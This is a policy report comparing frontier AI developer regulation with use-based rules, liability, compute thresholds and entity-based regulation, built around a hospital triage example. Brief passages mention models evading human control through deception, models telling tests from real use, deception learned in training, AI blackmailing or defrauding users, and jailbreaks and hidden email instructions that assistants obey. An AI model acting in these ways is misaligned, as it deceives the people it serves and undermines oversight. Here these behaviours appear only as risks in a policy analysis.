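# How regulation of frontier AI before deployment should fit with other AI regulation

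## Frontier regulation and the other ways of governing AI

Frontier AI regulation consists of binding duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These duties apply during development and before release, with some follow-up afterwards. Most other law that affects AI applies later and to others, such as a hospital that uses AI software on its patients, an employer who screens applicants with it, or a manufacturer whose product injures someone. People who agree that AI needs rules still disagree about how the earlier and later duties should fit together.

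A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for regulating frontier AI models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose the word "could" because many of the duties they had in mind apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They left out narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program used to search for poisons, because they thought more targeted laws might suit those better.

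### One model from plan to withdrawal

Triage in emergency departments is an example that makes the parties easier to tell apart. Staff rank patients by clinical urgency. Ranking a mild case too high takes up scarce staff and beds, while ranking a serious one too low causes a delay that, as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* notes, endangers the patient. Hospitals have begun to use AI for related work. In a pilot at the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, an AI voice agent on the nurse triage line cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, and the institute is now extending it to all eight of its locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

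Suppose a hospital ranks its emergency patients using a tool that runs on a general-purpose model. The hospital did not train that model and probably could not have. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), health organisations hold confidential data that general models lack, but they generally cannot afford the computing and expertise.

The company that trains the original model is the upstream developer. It first plans how much data, how many chips and how much training compute to use. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip makers and cloud companies supply the hardware, and data companies supply some of the data. In pre-training, the developer runs the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it refines the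 model with worked examples and feedback on the model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers test models as they build them. For frontier regulation, the important tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Once the model works, the company may use it internally to write code or help with research, often before any public release. Outsiders know little about this internal deployment.

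In this report, "deployment" on its own means making a model available to users outside the developer, and "pre-deployment" covers everything before that. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the developer watch for misuse, update the model and cut customers off. It can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, known as weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and change the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

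Next, a health-software company turns the model into a triage product. It might train the model further on a smaller set of emergency-room notes (fine-tuning), connect it to patient records and filter its output. That makes the company a downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies someone else's model or builds an application on it. There are many such developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a figure of over 900,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, many apparently altered versions of earlier ones. During 2023 the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000. Entry is cheap because fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

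The hospital is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. (The term is ambiguous, because the upstream developer also "deploys" the model.) The hospital decides which patients the tool ranks, whether a nurse can overrule the ranking, and what staff do when the software fails.

Eventually the upstream developer withdraws the model, because a better one has replaced it or someone has found a danger in it. If the triage tool reaches the model through an API, the tool changes or stops that day. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to roll a model back at short notice, so they advised against uses in which a sudden roll-back would itself be dangerous, unless robust measures guard against that. Triage in an emergency department is a fair example of such a use. If the model's weights are public, withdrawing it doesn't stop the hospital's copy, or anyone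 else's, from running.

Companies often fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Knowledge is more clearly divided between developers and users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how people will use them, while users understand the use but may not know the failure modes. No single party controls the whole chain. Much of the argument about who should bear legal duties stems from this division of knowledge and control.

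### Where each instrument takes hold

Governments have six main families of instruments, and each one reaches the triage tool at a different point.

| Instrument | Who has to act | When it takes hold | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on frontier developers | Upstream developer | From planning to release, with follow-up | The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities before selling access |
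| Rules on uses and sectors | Downstream developer and deployer | When someone builds or uses a system for a regulated purpose | The software company shows that the tool ranks patients properly, and the hospital supervises it |
| Liability | Whoever the law holds responsible | After harm | A patient who waited too long sues |
| Controls on chips and computing | Chip makers, cloud companies and their customers | Before training | The developer must accept oversight to obtain its chips |
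| Competition law | Companies with market power | At any stage | The software company can change its model supplier |
| Defences in society | Public bodies, infrastructure operators, the hospital itself | Before, during and after an incident | The hospital secures its network and can triage without the tool |

Rules on frontier developers must identify whom they cover before anyone has tested the model, and lawmakers have mostly used training compute to do this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and regulators can check it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself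 a proxy for risk. A fixed threshold also catches fewer of the capable models as training methods become more efficient. One alternative is entity-based regulation, which is triggered by a feature of the company, such as its research spending, and covers the company's risky activities as a whole.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties in such regimes into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, informing it about physical and computer security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Licensing goes further by requiring the developer to get government permission before developing or releasing a model.

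Use-based regulation starts from what a system is for. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, alongside credit scoring and the screening of job applicants, though the duties attached to that list do not apply yet. A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas illustrates why triage deserves separate attention. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026) reports that language models used for triage may pick up the same stigmas that affect human staff. The researchers gave several models pairs of real patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing the patient who deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department flipped the model's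 choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This was a controlled experiment, not a test of a live system, and the results varied a good deal by model. An evaluation that looks for help with weapons would not find this kind of fault, but a check against a hospital's past patients, which the researchers recommended, might.

Conversely, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably at the model level than when every downstream company has to build its own overlapping safeguard.

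Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, though the prospect of paying can make a company careful beforehand. In the triage case, a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the original model, the software company's changes or the hospital's procedures. One alternative to new regulation that Williams and colleagues list is to clarify how existing tort law applies to downstream developers. Liability can also supplement licensing. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, one contributor to the 2023 paper argued that a company that has met its licence conditions should still be liable for some harms, since otherwise the conditions risk becoming a box-ticking exercise.

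The same note called for competition rules alongside licensing, because licences raise barriers to entry and can entrench leading companies. Another worry is how long controls on chips will work. Because the newest chips are scarce, a government can make access to them conditional on accepting oversight. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many projects now depend less on large central computing facilities, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

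The last family, societal resilience, is society's ability to prevent, absorb or repair harm from a capability that is already available. Examples include stronger critical infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. These measures help even if the model's developer broke the law or was never within a regulator's reach.

In the United States, it also matters whether the federal government or a state regulates, because federal law can override state law (preemption). A new federal law could therefore invalidate a state's rules on developers, uses or liability.

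### Three problems and a question left open

Hospitals, banks and employers already answer to regulators, so separate rules for developers of AI models need a justification. Anderljung and 23 co-authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, offered one in 2023. They accepted that sector-specific rules were valuable, but gave three reasons to expect them to miss some of the most severe risks.

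Anderljung and colleagues described an "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and compute, but particular skills can appear suddenly, and nobody can test for every task a general model might perform. Users keep finding new abilities after release, by prompting the model better or connecting it to other software. Some researchers think the sudden jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. Testing has since become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

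The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after its release. Users "jailbreak" models with prompts that defeat their safeguards, and an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email that an AI assistant then follows. Developers also cannot know, while building a model, the context in which its output will be used. The same paragraph can serve a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

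Frontier AI capabilities also proliferate through publication, imitation and theft. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is cheap, so many more people can misuse a model than can make one. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights online within a week. Stanford researchers then spent under $600 fine-tuning LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. A thief can take a model even before its release, when rules about its use do not yet apply.

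In the triage example, the health regulator can inspect the tool, the software company and the hospital. It has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could also help someone design a pathogen, and no power over a stranger who uses the model for that. In 2023 this danger was still a forecast, and the authors wrote that existing models did not appear to have such capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025 several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

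The paper proposes safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, possibly through licences, as one part of a broader set of policies. Its closing section expresses hope that acting early will have "many downstream benefits" but concedes that many risks and harms would remain. It also lists the relation to other AI regulation among the details still to be worked out. If millions of people could one day build frontier models, the paper adds, more effort might have to go into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses.

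Later work has mostly agreed that frontier regulation and other AI regulation belong together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends frontier rules for the United Kingdom as a complement to rules on uses, and *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) warns governments against treating duties on model providers as a full substitute for authority downstream. This general agreement leaves open how far the hospital may rely on the developer's tests, which of those tests the software company must repeat, and who pays when the ranking is wrong.

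There are four competing views on how to govern AI. Supporters of frontier regulation would rely mainly on duties for the few companies that build the most capable models, alongside other measures. Advocates of use-based regulation would start with how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, because the harm happens there and regulators already know those fields. Those who favour liability would write fewer rules in advance and rely on the prospect of having to pay for harm, with private insurers and auditors doing much of the oversight. Those who expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the law requires would focus on preparing society to withstand them.

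## The case for rules on frontier developers as one layer among several

One reason to put duties on developers is that governments can identify them more easily than the people who might misuse their models. Anderljung and colleagues argue that if developers cannot predict which dangerous skills a model will have, governments cannot predict who will exploit those skills. Rules for a handful of safety-critical sectors may then miss the criminals, terrorists and hostile states who pose the greatest risk.

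Frontier developers are few and easy to find. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten companies in the United States that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars building frontier systems. A law that makes these companies test a model, guard it against theft and hold it back when necessary lowers the risk from every later user, including users whom no law would reach.

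Rules about use come too late to prevent the theft of a model before its release. Deception may be a similar problem, because a model could learn to deceive people during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its eventual users would have little ability to notice. They also point out that regulating users makes little sense if the worry is that an AI system might blackmail or defraud them.

Supporters expect frontier rules to help the rest of the system too. Anderljung and colleagues "tentatively believe" that dealing with problems upstream makes it easier for smaller companies to build applications with confidence. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes frontier rules as a layer on top of targeted rules in areas such as housing and consumer protection. The frontier layer deals with harms that only the most capable models can cause, and sector regulators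 keep to the fields they know. This division of labour is probably the position's greatest attraction, because health regulators and weapons experts don't have to learn each other's fields.

But the unpredictability that weakens sector rules also weakens the developer's tests. The 2023 paper quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a company must release a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. The paper therefore calls for duties that continue after release.

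### Standards, visibility and compliance

The regime that Anderljung and colleagues proposed has three parts: standards for developers to meet, information for regulators, and ways to make companies comply.

Few standards existed in 2023, so the proposal described how to develop them. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked would become national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. Governments could speed this up by funding research on testing and by buying only AI systems that have been tested.

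The paper also proposed initial standards. A developer would assess what dangerous things a model can do and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Because training can take months, the developer might run some of these tests on copies saved partway through. Outside experts would also examine the model. They would need enough time, money and access to test it as a real user might, since a shallow audit can give false assurance. The results would determine how the developer releases the model. After release, the developer would run a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months and before any large update.

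The paper suggested stricter practices for frontier models alone. A developer might avoid large jumps in computing power beyond the biggest model already known to be safe, or use small-scale experiments to predict a model's abilities before training it.

Regulators need information to know whether any of this is happening. They can invite companies to disclose it, require them to report it, send in auditors, or protect whistleblowers. The information is worth stealing, so the paper advises regulators to collect only what they clearly need and limit who can see it.

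The mildest way to secure compliance is self-regulation, in which companies certify that they follow a standard. The paper describes this as useful for building expertise but probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could go further by demanding documents, inspecting sites, naming offenders, fining them and barring them from the market. Those penalties come after a company has broken the rules, whereas a licence requires the company to satisfy the government before it acts.

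Air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require permission of this kind. A licence to release a model would resemble drug approval, where a company cannot sell a medicine until it has tested it properly. A licence to *develop* a model is more unusual, but the paper cites precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. An AI developer might similarly have to show, before starting a training run, that it has assessed the risks and can protect its model from theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes furthest, proposing that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.

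These comparisons support the principle of requiring permission more strongly than they support any particular licence for AI. A drug company tests a medicine for a stated condition, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations were at an early stage and needed to become more standardised, more objective and better at indicating real danger. A licence based on a poor test would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

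### What a clean result permits

The results of the assessment would place a model in one of four classes. Anderljung and colleagues illustrated them with hypothetical systems.

| What the assessment finds | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release it without extra limits under frontier rules |
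| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it with close monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties; perhaps clear it after about 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some uses |
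| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order their manufacture | Keep it unreleased, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

The paper says that restrictions from other AI regulation "could and should continue to apply" even to a model with no severe risk. A clean result only means that the model is very unlikely to threaten public safety on a large scale, so the hospital and its software supplier would still have to check that it ranks emergency patients fairly.

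A model's class also depends on conditions outside the developer's company. Under the 2023 proposal, a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could already do without it. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find elsewhere, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Better defences can also lower the risk. The proposal calls for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for worrying sequences, and a model that helps design pathogens is less dangerous if nobody will make the DNA for them. A regulator of frontier models would therefore need to follow the work of other parts of government, and might have to reclassify a model when defences improve or fail.

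### The limits its advocates accept

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive. The case for licensing has since grown stronger by their own test, because by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out weapons risks.

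They also left narrow models to targeted laws because someone who builds a program to find poisons knows what it is for, and so is easier to hold liable. They argued that existing laws should already cover such work, and that legislators should urgently amend them where they don't. A general model that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger still counts as a frontier model.

The paper expressed more concern about licensing's effect on competition. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. Regulators would also depend on those companies for expertise, and might come to share their interests. (Some of the paper's authors worked for companies likely to be among the first licence holders.) The paper therefore called for powers to stop abuses of market dominance and for public support to spread low-risk, beneficial systems. It also suggested subsidies to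 help smaller developers comply, and waiting periods before officials can move between the regulator and the industry.

A high threshold would spare most start-ups, but a successful one would cross it just as it began to threaten the leading companies, and would then face its largest new compliance costs. Competition authorities would have to watch the market from the beginning, because the frontier regulator would have other priorities and an interest in keeping the number of companies manageable.

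Other supporters of frontier rules wanted to start with more modest measures. Toner and Fist, policy researchers in Washington, reported in October 2023 on a summer of workshops with supporters and sceptics. They concluded that the government should first learn more about what developers were doing. One option was a registry of large models. A developer would have to register a model before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it, just as a corporation registers in the states where it wants to do business. The developer would report the training compute, basic facts about the data and design, test results, and its security and risk management.

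Toner and Fist thought it was too early to impose most other duties, because there were no mature practices for managing frontier risks, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy burdens might lead companies to build systems that fell outside the rules. Security against theft was closest to ready because standards from other kinds of software already applied. They preferred to have companies report the dangerous-capability evaluations they already ran, and to make those evaluations mandatory over time. Running the registry would also give a regulator the staff and knowledge to do more later.

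Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept the same shortage of knowledge but would impose legal duties on companies sooner. They recommend starting with mostly general duties, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public, so regulators and outside experts must closely watch how developers interpret a general duty. Starting with general duties avoids writing immature tests into law, but it makes the system depend heavily on skilled regulators, whom Toner and Fist said governments lacked.

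Toner and Fist also warned that frontier rules would address "only a small fraction" of the policy problems that AI raises. Discrimination, disinformation and job losses, for example, do not come mainly from the most advanced systems. A hospital could buy a simple statistical program that ranks patients unfairly, and frontier rules would not cover the program.

### Which models the rules should catch

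Supporters of frontier rules disagree most about which models the rules should cover. "Frontier" can mean the most advanced models or any model above a certain level of danger. A law that follows the most advanced models stops covering older ones even though they are no safer than before, while a law that sets a fixed level of danger eventually covers models far behind the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by danger, although some of them preferred the other approach. Toner and Fist chose the most advanced models because they mainly wanted governments to understand what was coming.

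Either definition needs a practical test, and the usual choice has been training compute. The 2023 paper discussed exempting models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, and companies that can afford that much can usually afford to comply. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by formula over time to keep pace with more efficient training methods. Because someone could take an open-weight model from just below the threshold and train it further, the paper also suggested minimal rules on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

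Reasoning models then created a larger difficulty. OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. It works through a problem before answering, and it generally does better when it has more computing power to spend on the answer. Computing used to run a model, as opposed to training it, is called inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough rule for comparing the two, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

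effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A user then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude. The rule gives 24 + (0.7 × 4), or 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the threshold, even though its training hasn't changed.

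The rule is only an approximation. Extra reasoning helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a point. It is also expensive, which limits how many people can use a model this way. But OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. A regulator could count inference compute as well, but as Ord notes, the law would then depend on how someone runs a model as well as on what the model is. That would turn a rule on developers partly into a rule on use. Ord's possible fix is to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover more of the right models, but the line would be less clear.

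A training compute threshold can miss capable small models even when they run at ordinary settings. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 came out, though its training compute was probably well below 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can also run many small models together on one task, and a threshold for single models doesn't cover the combination.

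Post-training makes a model's training compute harder to count. Post-training once used about 1% of the total, but by mid-2025 observers put its share at 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legislature would have to answer, including whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether failed runs count, and whether the rules cover a smaller model trained using a better design that a large model discovered. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so a model could be regulated in one but not the other.

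Companies would have reason to choose the answer that suits them. Toner and Fist compare this with American banking, where people responded to a duty to report transactions above $10,000 by splitting large payments into smaller ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and running a model with an unusually large amount of inference compute.

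A fixed threshold can also catch too much, because ordinary companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this complaint in October 2026 about a draft bill from Anthropic with a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Despite all this, nobody has found a clearly better property of models to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That is closer to what people mean by "frontier", but a developer can apply it only once there is a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a law cannot easily regulate how a company chooses its training data if the company doesn't learn until after release that the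 law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous behaviour would reward developers for not looking for it. The California report recommends using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter, with other evidence to decide which models need more scrutiny. That seems the most defensible role for it. A regulator can use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide where to look first, but a model below it is not necessarily safe.

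### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. (Dean Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) Their sample law applies to any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and legislators understand it better. A high threshold also exempts start-ups.

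Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like finance than medicine. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because development is slow and a company's later actions usually do not make a medicine that has left the factory more dangerous. It regulates many financial companies as institutions, because products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, a frontier AI developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them, and an attack on one widely used system could disrupt businesses across the economy.

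The comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is harder to apply to an open-weight model. Like a drug that has been shipped, an open-weight model is out of the company's control, but unlike a drug, it can be altered by the people who receive it. Supervising the developer continuously is too late once the weights are public, so the decision to publish them needs a separate check.

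Entity-based rules work best against dangers that don't come from any one model. Rules that cover only the properties of models would miss many of them. For example, a foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build powerful models. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems, or it might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other software, strategies and staff.

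Entity-based rules also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and connect them to new tools, so a duty to report each "new" one is hard to define. Instead, a company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and separately before any decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk.

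Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open the duties developers would have, which could range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. They do not want to abolish rules on models and uses, although they doubt that use-based rules would be any lighter. They also allow for a hybrid, in which training one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under supervision.

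Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed something close to that hybrid in 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its duties concern weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it releases. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would also vary its duties with the size of the developer.

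ARI goes well beyond the 2023 registry. Each developer would publish a safety plan, and the government would set minimum standards for those plans. New standards could not protect the public less than the old ones. Government examiners would check both that the company follows its plan and that the plan is good enough. Private auditors might later take over some of the checks on whether a company follows its plan, but they would never judge whether the plan is good enough. This distinction is sensible because a company can fully comply with a weak plan. Developers would also report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they had asked a court to extend it.

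The blueprint is unusually specific about how these duties fit with other law. Meeting the federal standard would satisfy a state's requirement only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well, and states could demand more. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits, so courts could still consider whether it had been careful. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

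### The small company and the published model

An obvious test for all of these triggers is whether they cover a small company with a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and it warns against thresholds based on ordinary measures of company size. Headcount would miss some leading AI companies and catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting AI research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, excludes those large firms but can still miss small AI developers. A company that builds a dangerous model for $50 million escapes their $1 billion trigger. It also escapes ARI's, even if it somehow passes 10²⁶ FLOP, because ARI requires both conditions.

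Large companies might try to look small by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about this because courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and because so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger fine-tunes it to help with biological weapons. The stranger has spent too little to meet either trigger. Regulators can still act against the original developer, but they can prevent the release only before publication. The 2023 classes would help if a regulator applied them strictly. A developer can't keep weights from high-risk parties while offering them to everyone, so a model with notable uncertainty would have to stay on the developer's servers for the time being. That would protect the public from the first release,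 but researchers and small businesses would lose the benefits of an open model. It also wouldn't stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, which works for a company that wants customers there but not for a file that anyone can copy.

Caputo suggests that if many companies reached the frontier, a regulator could follow the few methods that produce new capabilities instead of following every company, or could examine similar models as a group. Both approaches save effort, but they depend on knowing in advance where danger is likely to come from. If small models became capable of serious harm in unpredictable ways, Caputo thinks there would be little alternative to more monitoring, which would threaten users' rights.

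Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate once dangerous capabilities spread this widely. They would still supervise the leading companies, whose systems would present new risks, but say they have no very good answer for less advanced models. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They do support massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

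## The case for regulating uses and sectors

Advocates of use-based regulation would attach most legal duties to particular uses of AI. They argue that the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and that a model's developer usually cannot see the setting, while the hospital, bank or employer using the model can, as can their existing regulators.

### What the developer cannot see

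The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only say that a project is due soon and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the model is never given. To be certain that a model would not write phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

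Disinformation presents the same difficulty. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so they think developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They also make their claim mainly about misuse and say it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

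The biology example supports O'Keefe's view better than the phishing example does. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on creating pathogens was already online, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a terrorist. But a developer does not need to be sure, because refusing the questions most specific to weapons could still make an attack harder while hindering legitimate research less.

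An obvious objection to use-based regulation is that criminals will ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the point where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Detecting misuse afterwards is easier than preventing it, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes the attack itself.

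This answer works well for phishing, but the upstream developer would often have to do the monitoring, so it is partly a rule on developers. Monitoring would also miss a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. An email scanner would still help in that case, but there is no comparable filter for a pathogen once someone has released it.

Narayanan and Kapoor still see a purpose in testing models before release, which is to learn what attackers will soon be able to do so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that finds its model is good at hacking may have no way to prevent misuse, and so has a reason not to test for this.

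### The framing trap

The context argument also casts doubt on the tests that frontier rules rely on. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with software built for one task, such as scoring loan applications. A tester of the loan software knows what it is for, can define the inputs it will receive, and can check its predictions against known outcomes. Other testers can repeat the measurement.

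A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues find that the scores are often poor predictors of how the model will perform in real work. Downstream developers then change the model's behaviour through fine-tuning and prompting. Evaluating the model alone therefore falls into the "framing trap", an earlier term from Selbst and others for judging a technology without the people and institutions around it.

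Suppose that an advertising agency and a hospital use the same model, which misreads 1% of the documents it receives. The agency gives it 1,000 product descriptions and asks for an advertisement for each. About ten of the advertisements contain a false claim. A copywriter reads them all and catches most of the false claims. Any advertisements that still contain one may mislead customers and break consumer law, but the agency can withdraw them.

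The hospital gives the model notes on 1,000 patients and asks which can safely wait. It misreads about ten again. If all ten have mild conditions, the hospital may waste some staff time, but if two are having heart attacks, the delay could kill them. The harm depends on which patients the model misjudges, how long the queue is and whether a nurse checks the ranking, while a test of the model alone would show a 1% error rate in both cases.

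Since advertising and patient screening have so little in common, a rule that covers the model in both has to rely on technical features such as training compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad but shallow, and warn that companies can evade them, much as seed producers got around European rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules covered plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. They still got crops with the traits they wanted, and the risks may have been as large or larger.

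The framing trap is a strong reason not to treat a developer's test as proof that a triage tool is safe. It is a weaker objection to dangerous-capability evaluations, because the danger they test for depends on an attacker's skills and equipment rather than on how a particular hospital treats its patients.

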